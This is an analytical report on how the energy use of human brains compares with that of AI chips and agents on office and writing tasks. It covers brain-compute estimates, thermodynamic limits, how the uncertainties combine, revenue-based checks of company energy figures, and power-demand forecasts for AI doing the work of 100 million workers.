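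The chip figures are for top speed, while the brain's figure is an average over ordinary use. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about an H100 answering questions, the chip performs about 0.2 trillion operations per joule, 17 to 175 times fewer than the brain.

The comparison also assumes that one synaptic signal is worth one multiplication, which Olin-Ammentorp calls "undoubtedly reductive". If a computer needs 100 operations to reproduce a synapse's response to each signal, the brain's figure rises to between 350 and 3,500 trillion operations per joule. Allowing for both possibilities, the brain could be from a third as efficient as a GB300 at full speed to 330 times as efficient.

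### Carlsmith's estimate

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to quantify the brain's computing power. It draws on conversations with more than 30 experts to estimate how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software.

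Carlsmith puts most weight on estimates based on modelling the brain's mechanisms. About 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each firing 0.1 to 1 times a second, send 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals across synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Allowing 100 to a million operations per neuron per second to work out when each neuron should fire gives the same range.

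Another method estimates the whole brain's computation from a part whose job computers can already do. The image-recognition program EfficientNet-B2 takes about a billion operations to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second. Carlsmith guessed what share of the brain does this job and how much bigger the program would have to be to do it as well as a person. The resulting estimates for the whole brain run from 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, and Carlsmith calls the guesses "very made-up". The same method applied to the retina gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>.

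Carlsmith mentions, but did not check, a rougher method that compares signal traffic in the brain with traffic in supercomputers. One version gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Another method, based on the physics of heat, gives an upper limit.

Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> are needed. This table shows the power that chips would draw at full speed.

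| Operations per second | H100, 16-bit | GB300, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> (bottom of the range) | 7 W | 0.9 W |
| 10<sup>15</sup> (probably enough) | 700 W | 90 W |
| 10<sup>17</sup> (top of the range) | 70 kW | 9 kW |
| 10<sup>21</sup> (probably more than enough) | 700 MW | 90 MW |

A GB300 would need a twentieth of the brain's power to match a brain at the bottom of the range, and 450 times the brain's power at the top. The newer chip lowers every figure by a factor of about eight but does not narrow the range.

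The table also assumes that the chips have enough memory, but Carlsmith points out that they often don't. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes of information, while the largest system in the survey holds 0.288 terabytes. Storing a model that size would take 200 to 2,000 such systems. At 1,400 watts each, they would draw between 0.3 and 3 megawatts, even if the model's arithmetic needed only a few hundred watts.

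Batching, or running many copies of a model together, reduces the energy each copy uses. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Cannell (2022) estimates that about 1,000 graphics chips could hold a brain-sized model and run 1,000 copies of it at once. Each copy would use about 1 kilowatt, or 50 times a brain's 20 watts.

### A simulated brain and the US power supply

Some estimates are far above Carlsmith's range. Stiefel and Coggan concluded in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) that a machine more intelligent than a person would need far more power than the United States can generate. Chiel and colleagues, including Coggan, repeated the conclusion in 2026.

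Stiefel and Coggan started from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Their calculation goes like this:

- Simulating one second of activity in 10 million mouse neurons took a supercomputer more than eight hours at 270 kilowatts, or about 7.8 billion joules.
- A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so each second would take about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules. Keeping up with a real brain would therefore take 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts.
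- They multiplied by three for a machine that is to people as people are to chimpanzees, whose brains are a third the size of ours. That gives 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts.

Stiefel and Coggan's paper gives 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts because of an arithmetic error. It divides 2.7 gigawatts by a brain power of 12 watts and gets 9 × 10<sup>8</sup> instead of 2.25 × 10<sup>8</sup>. The corrected figure is about 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, which is still 200 times US generating capacity of about 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> watts, so the error makes little difference to the conclusion. Stiefel and Coggan also think a superintelligence might have to outdo all eight billion people together, which would multiply the total by eight billion.

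The Blue Brain supercomputer ran for eight hours at about 1.5 quadrillion operations a second to simulate one second of activity. Scaled up to a human brain, that is about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for each second, four million times the top of Carlsmith's range. The gap comes mostly from how much biology each estimate includes. Carlsmith counts only what affects the signals that neurons send each other, and assumes that a model can leave out or summarise the rest.

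Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they hold that equal intelligence takes an equal amount of computation, however clever the program. They allow that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000. Applied to the corrected figure, that saving brings the power down to 240 gigawatts, a fifth of US generating capacity. That would still be an enormous amount for one mind, but it does not support their claim that the power needed would exceed the country's supply under any reasonable assumptions.

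Their premise is also hard to test because they don't count success at particular tasks, such as writing text, as evidence of human-level intelligence. Even if they are right about a machine that matches people at everything, their estimate doesn't show how much energy a model needs to write a report.

### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for one kind of step in computing. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states of a computer and its surroundings to shrink, so the surroundings have to take up at least a small amount of heat. The minimum, called the Landauer limit, is

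energy per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second.

Carlsmith used Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to set a rough ceiling on computation. If each arithmetic operation erases at least one bit, a computer running on 20 watts at body temperature can do at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. The ceiling falls to about 10<sup>21</sup> with 8-bit numbers, and to about 10<sup>19</sup> with the way chips multiply today. The ceiling isn't strict, because a computer can in theory do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits, and the brain may not work by anything like arithmetic.

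Even so, the ceiling casts doubt on the Blue Brain extrapolation. Its 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second are 60 times the number of bits a brain could erase per second, so most of that arithmetic probably simulates the brain's chemistry in detail rather than reproducing the brain's own computation.

### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the limit

Measured against the Landauer limit alone, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, the brain looks very inefficient. Each synaptic operation uses 0.03 to 0.3 trillionths of a joule, or 10 million to 100 million times that limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has argued that brains are about a million times less efficient than physics allows. The size of this gap matters to people who worry about sudden leaps in AI. If it is large, hardware could keep improving long after AI matches people, but if it is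 small, little room for improvement would remain by then.

Cannell argued that it is close, and that the raw limit is the wrong yardstick for three reasons:

- A switch working at the raw limit would fail about half the time, and a reliable one needs about 50 times as much energy.
- Synapses add up signals of varying strength, using large numbers of charged particles. Matching the precision of an 8-bit multiplication this way takes about 100,000 particles. For the whole brain, that comes to a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.
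- Signals have to travel along the brain's wiring, and Cannell treats each nanometre of wire as a step that uses up energy. This adds another 0.1 to 1 watt.

Together these come to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's power at about 10 watts, so the brain would use about 5 to 50 times the minimum power for a computer of its kind and size.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) disputed all three. A computer can use plenty of energy to hold a bit securely and recover most of it when erasing the bit. Physics also doesn't require a computer to use the synapse's method. An 8-bit digital multiplication needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any.

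The physicist Steven Byrnes explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that chips waste energy because they use the same voltage for wires and switches. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry a signal at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so wires use roughly 500,000 times as much energy as they need to. Laboratories have tested tiny voltage converters and new kinds of switch that could close the gap, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

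Another critic calculated that an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable loses about 0.06 femtojoules (10<sup>-15</sup> joules) per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the 10 that Cannell had given as the minimum. This counts against Cannell's minimum as a law of physics, although such a cable would not fit on a chip.

Cannell replied that these savings need "reversible" or other exotic computers that hardly anyone is trying to build, and agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future. A prize contest on the question, reported in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, gave awards to four critics. Its organiser had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view but became "much more skeptical".

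Physicists have disagreed about how efficient the brain is. Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), thought it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentioned that living things can use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), thought the brain's huge energy use was a reason to presume that evolution had made it very efficient. Both could be right, since evolution could have made the brain very efficient for the materials available and still left it far from the limit.

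The critics are right about the physics. Cannell's narrower claim is that engineers will find it hard to build ordinary chips that do a brain's arithmetic on much less power than a brain uses. That claim has held up better, because the ways around it all depend on technology that doesn't yet exist at scale.

### Why simulating a brain costs more than doing its work

Per-operation estimates can be misleading, as the example of writing a page in ten minutes shows. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a brain does 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations in that time. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that a chatbot writes a page of about the same length with 10<sup>14</sup>, or 6,000 times fewer. Running the brain's operations on an H100 at full speed would take about 120 Wh, while the chatbot's answer takes 0.3 Wh. Carlsmith's full range of estimates for the brain gives 1.2 to 12,000 Wh, so even the lowest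 figure is four times the energy the chatbot uses.

The estimates are too high because the brain does many other things while it writes, and because a model can produce the same page with different computations. The same is true of image recognition. EfficientNet-B2 classifies a picture with a billion operations, while a brain performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second does 100 trillion in the tenth of a second it takes to recognise one.

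In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) explains the limits of the method by comparing the brain to an old steel bridge. An engineer can work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, and so be confident that, say, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new bridge. But the old bridge doesn't show how few bricks a good design would need. Similarly, Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> is an estimate of what would be enough, and the minimum may be much lower.

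A comment under the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out that Carlsmith was careful to estimate only the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms, though people often read such figures as measures of how much computing the brain does. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* made a similar complaint about Cannell, parodying the essay's question as "how much brain do you need to simulate one brain". The answer is always one brain, which doesn't show how much of the brain's activity thinking requires. Cannell replied that the essay was about physical limits, and that no conventional computer could do everything a brain does on hundreds of times less energy. That may be true, but a task such as summarising a contract needs only a small part of what a brain does.

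### What the figures show about room for improvement

Per-operation figures are more useful for judging how much better chips could get. By DaemonicSigil's count, a 4-bit multiplication needs at most 0.16 electronvolts, and a GB300 at full speed uses about 3.6 million times that per multiplication. Physical law therefore won't stop chips from improving over any period a forecast is likely to cover.

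Engineering constraints may stop chips from becoming more efficient well before physical limits do. Cannell cites a model in which the last generation of conventional chips is only about three times as energy efficient as the chips of 2021. Lower precision can add to that gain, but going from 16 bits to 4 already achieves most of the possible savings.

Reducing data movement could save more energy than improving arithmetic. An H100 answering questions gets about a seventh of its rated operations per joule, mostly because it waits for memory, so keeping it fully busy would save as much energy as making the chip seven times more efficient. Cannell estimates that reading a brain-sized model from a graphics chip's memory 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain stores each connection's strength at the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' signals have to travel far, and they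 carry about 10,000 times less data. Olin-Ammentorp also thinks that putting memory and computing in the same place, as the brain does, would save AI more energy than making multiplication more efficient.

These energy-per-operation figures do not limit how many operations a task takes. Pocket Fritz matched Deep Blue at chess on a phone because it examined far fewer positions, and a comparison of the two machines' operations per joule would not show most of that energy saving.

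## How uncertain the comparison is

Comparing brains and AI systems task by task avoids guessing how many operations a brain performs, but every input to the energy ratio is still uncertain. For office work like the GDPval tasks, the brain uses 135 Wh. A strong agent in early 2026 used somewhere between 50 and 107 Wh per attempt. With a middle estimate of 73 Wh and a success rate of 70.9%, the agent uses 103 Wh per success. The ratio of brain energy to AI energy is then 1.3, not counting the time people spend checking the work. The true ratio could easily be three times higher or lower.

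### Measurement, variation and choice

Some of the uncertainty is measurement error. The average brain uses a definite amount of power, and a cached token on Anthropic's servers takes a definite amount of energy, though outsiders don't know how much. Better instruments or more disclosure would settle these numbers.

Some of the uncertainty comes from variation. People work at different speeds, and the same agent can use twice as many tokens on one run as on another. Perfect instruments wouldn't remove these differences, but they average out over many tasks.

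The rest of the uncertainty comes from choosing what to count, such as the whole brain's energy use or only the extra energy it uses for thinking, and measurement can't settle that choice.

An error in measured energy per token doesn't average out across tasks, because it affects all of them. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) accounts for this in a simulation of AI use at an Australian university with 20,000 students. It assigns each simulated university one of four model designs, based on open models such as Kimi K3, for all its requests, but draws request lengths separately. The average university used 17.3 MWh a year, and nine in ten used between 3.1 and 47.1 MWh, a factor of about 4 either side of the range's geometric midpoint. Part of that range comes from not knowing how many students and staff use AI or how often.

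In the simulation, the 10% of requests that used the most energy accounted for about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying the energy of a typical request by the number of prompts people type gave less than a third of the total, because this left out the long requests and the extra calls that agents make. Garland and Heneghan assumed the mix of tasks, so the exact shares are illustrative.

### Combining the errors

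Leaving out checking, the ratio is a product of five inputs:

energy ratio = (human time × brain power × success rate) ÷ (tokens × energy per token)

Because the inputs multiply, it makes sense to state each error as a factor. An error of "a factor of 2 either way" means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. If the errors are independent, some will push the ratio up while others push it down, and the combined factor follows from adding the squares of their logarithms:

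(ln combined factor)² = sum of (ln each factor)²

Suppose the uncertainty factors are 3 for tokens, 2 for energy per token, 1.5 each for human time and success rate, and 1.2 for brain power. The squared logarithms are 1.21, 0.48, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.03, which add up to 2.05. The square root is 1.43, so the combined factor is e<sup>1.43</sup>, or about 4.2. Multiplying the five factors gives 16, but the ratio would be that far off only if every error pushed it in the same direction.

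The next table replaces these round numbers with values from the evidence. Each factor is meant to cover the true value nine times in ten, though few of the published ranges come with a stated probability of covering it.

| Input | Round numbers | Average over many office tasks | One task by one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Energy per token | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Human time | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2 |
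| Success rate | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Brain power | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Combined | 4.2 | 3.5 | 6.3 |

Estimates of energy per token have two main sources of error. The first is the assumed energy of a cached read. Changing it from 1% to 25% of the energy of fresh input moved Hausfather's total by a little over a factor of 2 either way. The Climate Brink reports that he ran his tokens through three published methods, but all three start from a central value of about 10%, so their agreement doesn't test that value. The second source is how fast a server produces tokens. Garland and Heneghan tuned their model on 6 benchmark runs and then predicted 13 others. The typical error was a factor of 1.6, which implies that about nine in ten predictions would be within a factor of about 2.1. Together, the two sources make the estimate uncertain by a factor of 3. This may still be too small for a closed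 model, because the benchmark runs used models and chips that Garland and Heneghan could identify.

Artificial Analysis measured the average number of tokens over many tasks, but the share of those tokens that was new text and output is unknown. Depending on that share, the average energy use is between 50 and 107 Wh, an uncertainty of a factor of 1.5 either way. For a single task that nobody has run, the number of tokens is also a guess, and Anand's range of 75,000 to 600,000 gives a factor of almost 3 either way.

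The factor of 1.4 for human time is the ratio between the two averages in the GDPval paper, 404 minutes and 9.5 hours. Individual workers differ more, so they get a rough factor of 2, based on the fourfold difference between Hemingway's daily output and King's. The 70.9% success rate is for GPT-5.2 and the token count is for Opus 4.6, so the factor of 1.3 allows for a success rate anywhere from 55% to 92%. For a single task, the factor is 1.8 because OpenAI's agents succeeded between 25% and 79% of the time, depending on the kind of work. Average brain power is the best known of the five quantities, and the spread between people in the glucose studies gives a factor of 1.5 for an individual.

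Energy per token contributes 77% of the combined squared error in the average case. For a single task, energy per token and the token count contribute 35% each. The brain's power use contributes little in either case.

On these figures, the ratio for office work lies between about 0.4 and 4.6 on average, and between 0.2 and 8 for a single task. These ranges are too wide to tell whether the person or the agent uses less energy. The comparison is much more certain for short work. For the 500-word page, the ratio was 62. Suppose the model's energy use is uncertain by a factor of 5, as Oviedo and colleagues' results imply for nine answers in ten, the writer's time by a factor of 2, and brain power by a factor of 1.5. The combined factor is 6, so even at the low end the writer's brain uses 10 times as much energy as the model.

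Including checking makes the ratio less sensitive to uncertainty in the AI's energy use, because checking adds a fixed amount to the AI's side. Checking a GDPval task takes 36 Wh and redoing the failures takes 39 Wh, so even a model that used no energy couldn't raise the ratio above 135 ÷ 75, or 1.8. If the agent's 73 Wh is uncertain by a factor of 3.2, the ratio with checking ranges only from 0.4 to 1.4.

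### When the errors aren't independent

Adding squares is only correct if knowing one error reveals nothing about the others, and some of these errors are clearly linked.

Long agent runs use more tokens, and each token also takes more energy, partly because batching saves less in longer conversations, as *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports. If the errors in token count and energy per token had a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty factor for a single task would rise from 6.3 to 8.6. The correlation can also be negative, because in a short conversation a longer answer spreads the fixed energy of a request over more tokens, which lowers the energy per token.

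Hard tasks also tend to use more tokens and fail more often, and both lower the ratio. But tasks that take people longer usually take the agent more tokens too, so the numerator and denominator rise together and the ratio changes less. Bai and colleagues found that this relationship is weak in software work. A correlation of 0.3 between human time and tokens would lower the 8.6 to 7.7.

Links between uncertain inputs don't always affect the estimate much. Oviedo and colleagues treated a server's power draw and its speed as independent, although busy servers draw more power, and got similar results when they linked the two.

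### The boundary is a separate question

Counting only the extra power the brain uses during a task, about 1 watt instead of 20, cuts the ratio of human to AI energy twentyfold. Counting household electricity raises it about 25-fold. The GDPval ratio of 1.3 therefore becomes 0.07 with the first method and 33 with the second, a 500-fold range. All the measurement error and variation in the average case produce a 12-fold range.

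A study can only report a separate ratio, with its own range, for each boundary. The boundary should not be a sixth factor in the table, because the squared-logarithm method assumes each input has a true value that the estimate might miss, and there is no true boundary.

The ranges for each boundary also differ. The brain's task-evoked power use could be anywhere from nearly zero to 4 watts, so a ratio based on it has almost no lower limit. Statisticians know household electricity use quite precisely, but an average American uses 13 times as much as an average Indian, so the result depends on where the worker lives.

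The quality standard is another choice of this kind. Accepting any usable work from GPT-5 on GDPval, instead of only work that matches a professional's, doubles the energy ratio before checking is counted. No experiment can determine which standard a business should use.

### Checking the estimates against revenue and power supply

All of these estimates build up from tokens. A company's revenue and its electricity supply offer a check from the other end:

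average power = energy per dollar × annual revenue ÷ 8,760 hours

Couch calculated a power draw of 85 megawatts from 75 Wh per dollar and Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year. That can't exceed the capacity of the data centres Anthropic was using. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the capacity of their computing equipment at about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.0 to 1.9. This figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors about a competitor, so it may be biased.

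By this estimate, answering customers took 6% of Anthropic's capacity, but not all of the rest was available for that. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. If a third of the equipment serves customers and draws 70% of its maximum power, the limit is about 330 megawatts, or 290 Wh per dollar. So in January, Couch's figure could have been nearly four times too low and still have fit within this limit.

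The same check is much stricter with late-2026 numbers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion. Its computing capacity is less certain. 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026), a machine-written news item, reports from the company's share-sale filing that it expects more than 3.5 gigawatts by the end of the year. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) gives 5 gigawatts.

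| | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $81 billion |
| Capacity | 1.4 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Average power at 75 Wh per dollar | 85 MW | 690 MW |
| Share of capacity | 6% | 20% |
| Most energy per dollar that fits | 290 Wh | 88 Wh |

With 5 gigawatts, the last figure is 126 Wh. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year. Using that revenue instead gives 105 to 150 Wh.

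Anthropic's spending leads to a similar limit. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, or 48 cents per dollar of its $11.6 billion revenue. Downing's one third of that is 16 cents. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 per H100-hour in 2024. At $2, 16 cents buys about five minutes of an H100, which at 1,050 watts uses 84 Wh. The full price range gives 68 to 113 Wh. This isn't fully independent of the capacity check, because both rely on Downing's one third.

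The figure of 75 Wh per dollar passes this check. A value three times higher now looks very unlikely, because it would need an average of about 2.1 gigawatts for customers alone, 59% of the lower capacity figure. The agent energies in the GDPval comparison are more likely to be three times too high than three times too low, if a dollar still buys about as many tokens as it did in January. Nobody can confirm that from revenue alone, because subscribers and large customers don't pay list prices.

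The same approach gives a much higher figure for OpenAI than Altman's estimate implies. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, split about evenly between research and serving around a billion users. At 70% of maximum power, the serving half would use 16 Wh per user per day. Garland and Heneghan cite data showing that ChatGPT users sent about 26 messages a week in 2025. At Altman's 0.34 Wh each, that is 1.3 Wh a day, about a twelfth of what the servers could use. Spare capacity, image generation, long reasoning answers, coding agents and business customers presumably make up the difference, but the published figures don't separate them. Altman's number may be right for an average query and still be a poor guide to OpenAI's total energy use.

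### Errors that keep coming back

The most common and most damaging error is to count different parts of the energy use for the human and the AI. It usually produces a ratio in the thousands, or below a hundredth, for an ordinary task. The human figure may include a share of a household's electricity while the AI figure covers only the chips, or the AI figure may include training while the human figure leaves out the brain. Estimates also differ in how they scale up from the chips to the whole building. Epoch AI multiplies chips' rated power by 2.5 when it estimates the electricity needed for all AI chips, while Google's measurements imply a factor of 1.72.

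Logs can inflate token counts. Claude Code's files repeat lines, which nearly led Hausfather to overcount. Counting each request or message once, by its identification number, avoids this. Couch then priced his tokens at Anthropic's rates and got $481 for a month, within a dollar of the total from a separate cost-tracking tool. If a token count implies twice the real bill, something was probably counted twice. Counting the length of a conversation only once makes the total too low, because the model processes the conversation again at every step.

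People also quote energy figures from tests without batching as if they applied to a busy service. For Llama 3.1 70B, Oviedo and colleagues list a test without batching that comes to 1.01 Wh per answer after adjusting for numerical precision, and another under realistic conditions that comes to 0.05 Wh. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) scales an unbatched baseline of 0.12 Wh per request up to a million requests a day, a volume at which any commercial service would batch. Readers can spot this error by looking for a batch size of one, or for 16-bit or 32-bit numbers where a service would use 8-bit. They can also divide the server's power by the energy per token to get its speed. If a whole server produced fewer than a hundred tokens a second, it was nearly empty.

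Contest results come from skilled people who chose to compete, so their times are much shorter than an ordinary professional's. The Codeforces comparison counted about five minutes of a contestant's time for each GPT-4 query. If an employee needed 30 minutes for the same work, the ratio of human to model energy would be six times higher. The records that researchers use also often leave out people who gave up. This has probably happened if a table lists failures for the model but none for people.

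### What would narrow the range

An AI company could help most by publishing its energy per token for fresh input, cached reads and output, each at several conversation lengths. If that cut the error in energy per token from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the combined error for office work would fall from a factor of 3.5 to 1.9. Publishing only the energy of a cached read would bring it to about 2.6. Knowing the average brain's power exactly would leave it at 3.5. Publishing another median energy per question would do very little to improve estimates for agents.

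Without waiting for the companies, researchers could run an open model such as Kimi K3 on a server with a power meter, keep it as busy as a commercial service would, and give it a few dozen office tasks several times each. Professionals who do that kind of work would be timed on the same tasks. Graders who don't know which work came from the model would mark everything to one standard, and someone would time the checking as well. If the study measured tokens, human time and success rate to within 20%, and the two energy figures to within 10%, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 1.4. The result would hold for one model on one set of tasks, but it could show whether the person or the agent used less energy if the ratio were above 1.4 or below 0.7.

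## What the comparison implies for forecasts of power and chips

Even a rough energy ratio is good enough for a forecast, because how much work people will hand to AI is far more uncertain than the energy each task takes. To get from energy per task to power, a forecaster multiplies the energy AI uses for one worker's day by the number of workers and spreads it over 24 hours:

average power = workers × AI energy per worker per day ÷ 24 hours

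### AI work on the scale of 100 million workers

In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimates that the world has roughly a billion knowledge workers, so 100 million is about a tenth of them.

*LLMs are as energy efficient as brains* estimated that an agent uses 50 to 500 Wh on a GDPval task that takes a professional 404 minutes. A person completes about 1.2 of these tasks in an eight-hour day, so an agent doing the same work would use 59 to 594 Wh per day. For the work of 100 million people, that is 0.25 to 2.5 gigawatts (GW) averaged over 24 hours.

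Heavy users of agents use much more energy. Hausfather's agents averaged 3 kWh a day, and 100 million people using AI at that rate would need 12.5 GW. His range of 1.2 to 5.9 kWh a day gives 5 to 25 GW.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. At 75 Wh per dollar, the figure from Couch's coding sessions, that would take 180 kWh a day. If 100 million people used that much, they would need an average of 750 GW.

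| Case | AI energy per worker per day | Average power for 100 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval tasks, Anand's low figure | 59 Wh | 0.25 GW |
| GDPval tasks, reworked (103 Wh per success) | 122 Wh | 0.5 GW |
| GDPval tasks, Anand's high figure | 594 Wh | 2.5 GW |
| Hausfather's coding agents | 3,000 Wh | 12.5 GW |
| Median OpenAI researcher, mid-August 2026 | 45,000 Wh | 190 GW |
| Median OpenAI researcher, October 2026 | 180,000 Wh | 750 GW |

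Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* puts the world's electricity use in 2025 at 28,200 terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours), an average of about 3,200 GW. The table's bottom row is 23% of that, and its top row is less than 0.01%.

These are averages over the whole day. If everyone worked the same eight hours and wanted answers immediately, the data centres would need up to three times the capacity. They would need less if workers were spread across time zones.

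### Help for a worker and replacement of a worker

Hausfather and OpenAI's researchers were still doing their jobs, so the last three rows show how much AI people use as help. Working out the energy needed to replace a worker also requires knowing how much extra work they got done with that help.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people that suggests roughly how much agents raise productivity at OpenAI. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If they would be equally happy with either option, 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, and each gets 1.7 times as much done. METR's July note mentioned estimates of about two and four times from other AI researchers.

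If $2,400 of agents raises a worker's output to 1.7 times what it was, the agents add two thirds of a worker's output, and adding the output of 100 million workers would take about 1,100 GW. If the agents raise it to four times what it was, that would take 250 GW. All three multipliers are people's guesses about their own productivity.

The conversion from dollars to energy is crude too, because OpenAI's models in October may use much more or less energy per dollar than Anthropic's did in January. The Rundown AI also reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. Dividing 180 kWh by 46 hours gives 3.9 kilowatts for each running agent, nearly as much as four H100 chips use, including their share of the building's power. That looks high for a program that spends some of its time waiting for tests to finish, though the calculation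 mixes a median with an average.

The 750 GW case is also impossible at current prices. At $2,400 a day each, 100 million people would spend $88 trillion a year, roughly three quarters of the world's economic output. Prices would first have to fall a long way, and much of any fall would come from using fewer chips, and so less energy, for the same work.

October's figure is not a steady rate in any case. By mid-August the median researcher was using just over $600 a day, according to Fortune (2026), so use roughly quadrupled in about two months. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found the same pace in the company's agent use, valued at list prices.

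### Why parity with the brain settles little

A worker's brain uses 160 Wh in an eight-hour workday. For 100 million workers, that averages 0.67 GW over 24 hours. The power AI would need for the same work is 0.67 GW divided by the energy ratio. For office tasks the ratio probably lies between 0.4 and 4.6, which gives 0.15 to 1.7 GW. Ostrovsky expects the first phase of a single Meta data centre to have 1.7 GW by early 2028.

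So this forecast changes by less than 2 GW depending on whether the person or the agent uses less energy on a GDPval task, but by hundreds of GW depending on how much AI each worker uses. To reach 100 GW, AI would have to use 24 kWh for each worker's day, 150 times what the brain uses.

A company deciding whether to use AI compares its price with wages, so nothing in particular happens when AI matches the brain's energy efficiency. An AI that did a person's job on 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the power of the brain, would use $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, well under the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

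Its chips would be a much bigger problem. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* cites a construction cost of $35 billion for a one-gigawatt AI data centre. At that rate, 20 kilowatts of data centre capacity costs $700,000, or about $20 an hour over a four-year life.

### Electricity as a share of the price

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 75 Wh costs three quarters of a cent, so electricity makes up less than 1% of the list price. Of the $2,400 that the median OpenAI researcher used in a day, about $18 was for electricity. If power prices doubled and AI companies passed on the whole increase, AI prices would rise by less than 1%.

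The forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, gives electricity a much larger share. Its central values are:

- 12 million tokens for an eight-hour workday, at $1.40 per million tokens, or about $17
- 60% of the price spent on delivering the tokens
- 12% of the delivery cost spent on electricity, at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour

These figures give 20 kWh per workday, or about 5,000 TWh a year for a billion workers. For 100 million workers, the average power would be 57 GW. They also imply 1.2 kWh per dollar, 16 times Couch's figure. At that rate, generating Anthropic's October revenue would have required 11 GW, more than twice the highest published estimate of the company's total capacity.

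Two inputs account for most of the excess. The first is the 60%, which comes from company accounts and reports from 2025 and early 2026, but Anthropic's spending in the second quarter of 2026 suggests that about 16 cents of each dollar of revenue went on serving customers. The second is the electricity share, which is based on a data centre where one gigawatt of power costs $1.3 billion a year, or about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Converting that money back into energy at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour overstates the energy by a factor of about 2.5. Correcting both inputs lowers the forecast to about 130 Wh per dollar and 6 GW for 100 million workers.

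The post's estimate had already fallen about 70-fold. Its first version assumed 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million, or $700. After a reader pointed to data from real agent workflows, the author cut the assumptions to roughly 10 million tokens at $1 per million, or about $10. Such a large change after one comment shows how uncertain the estimate is.

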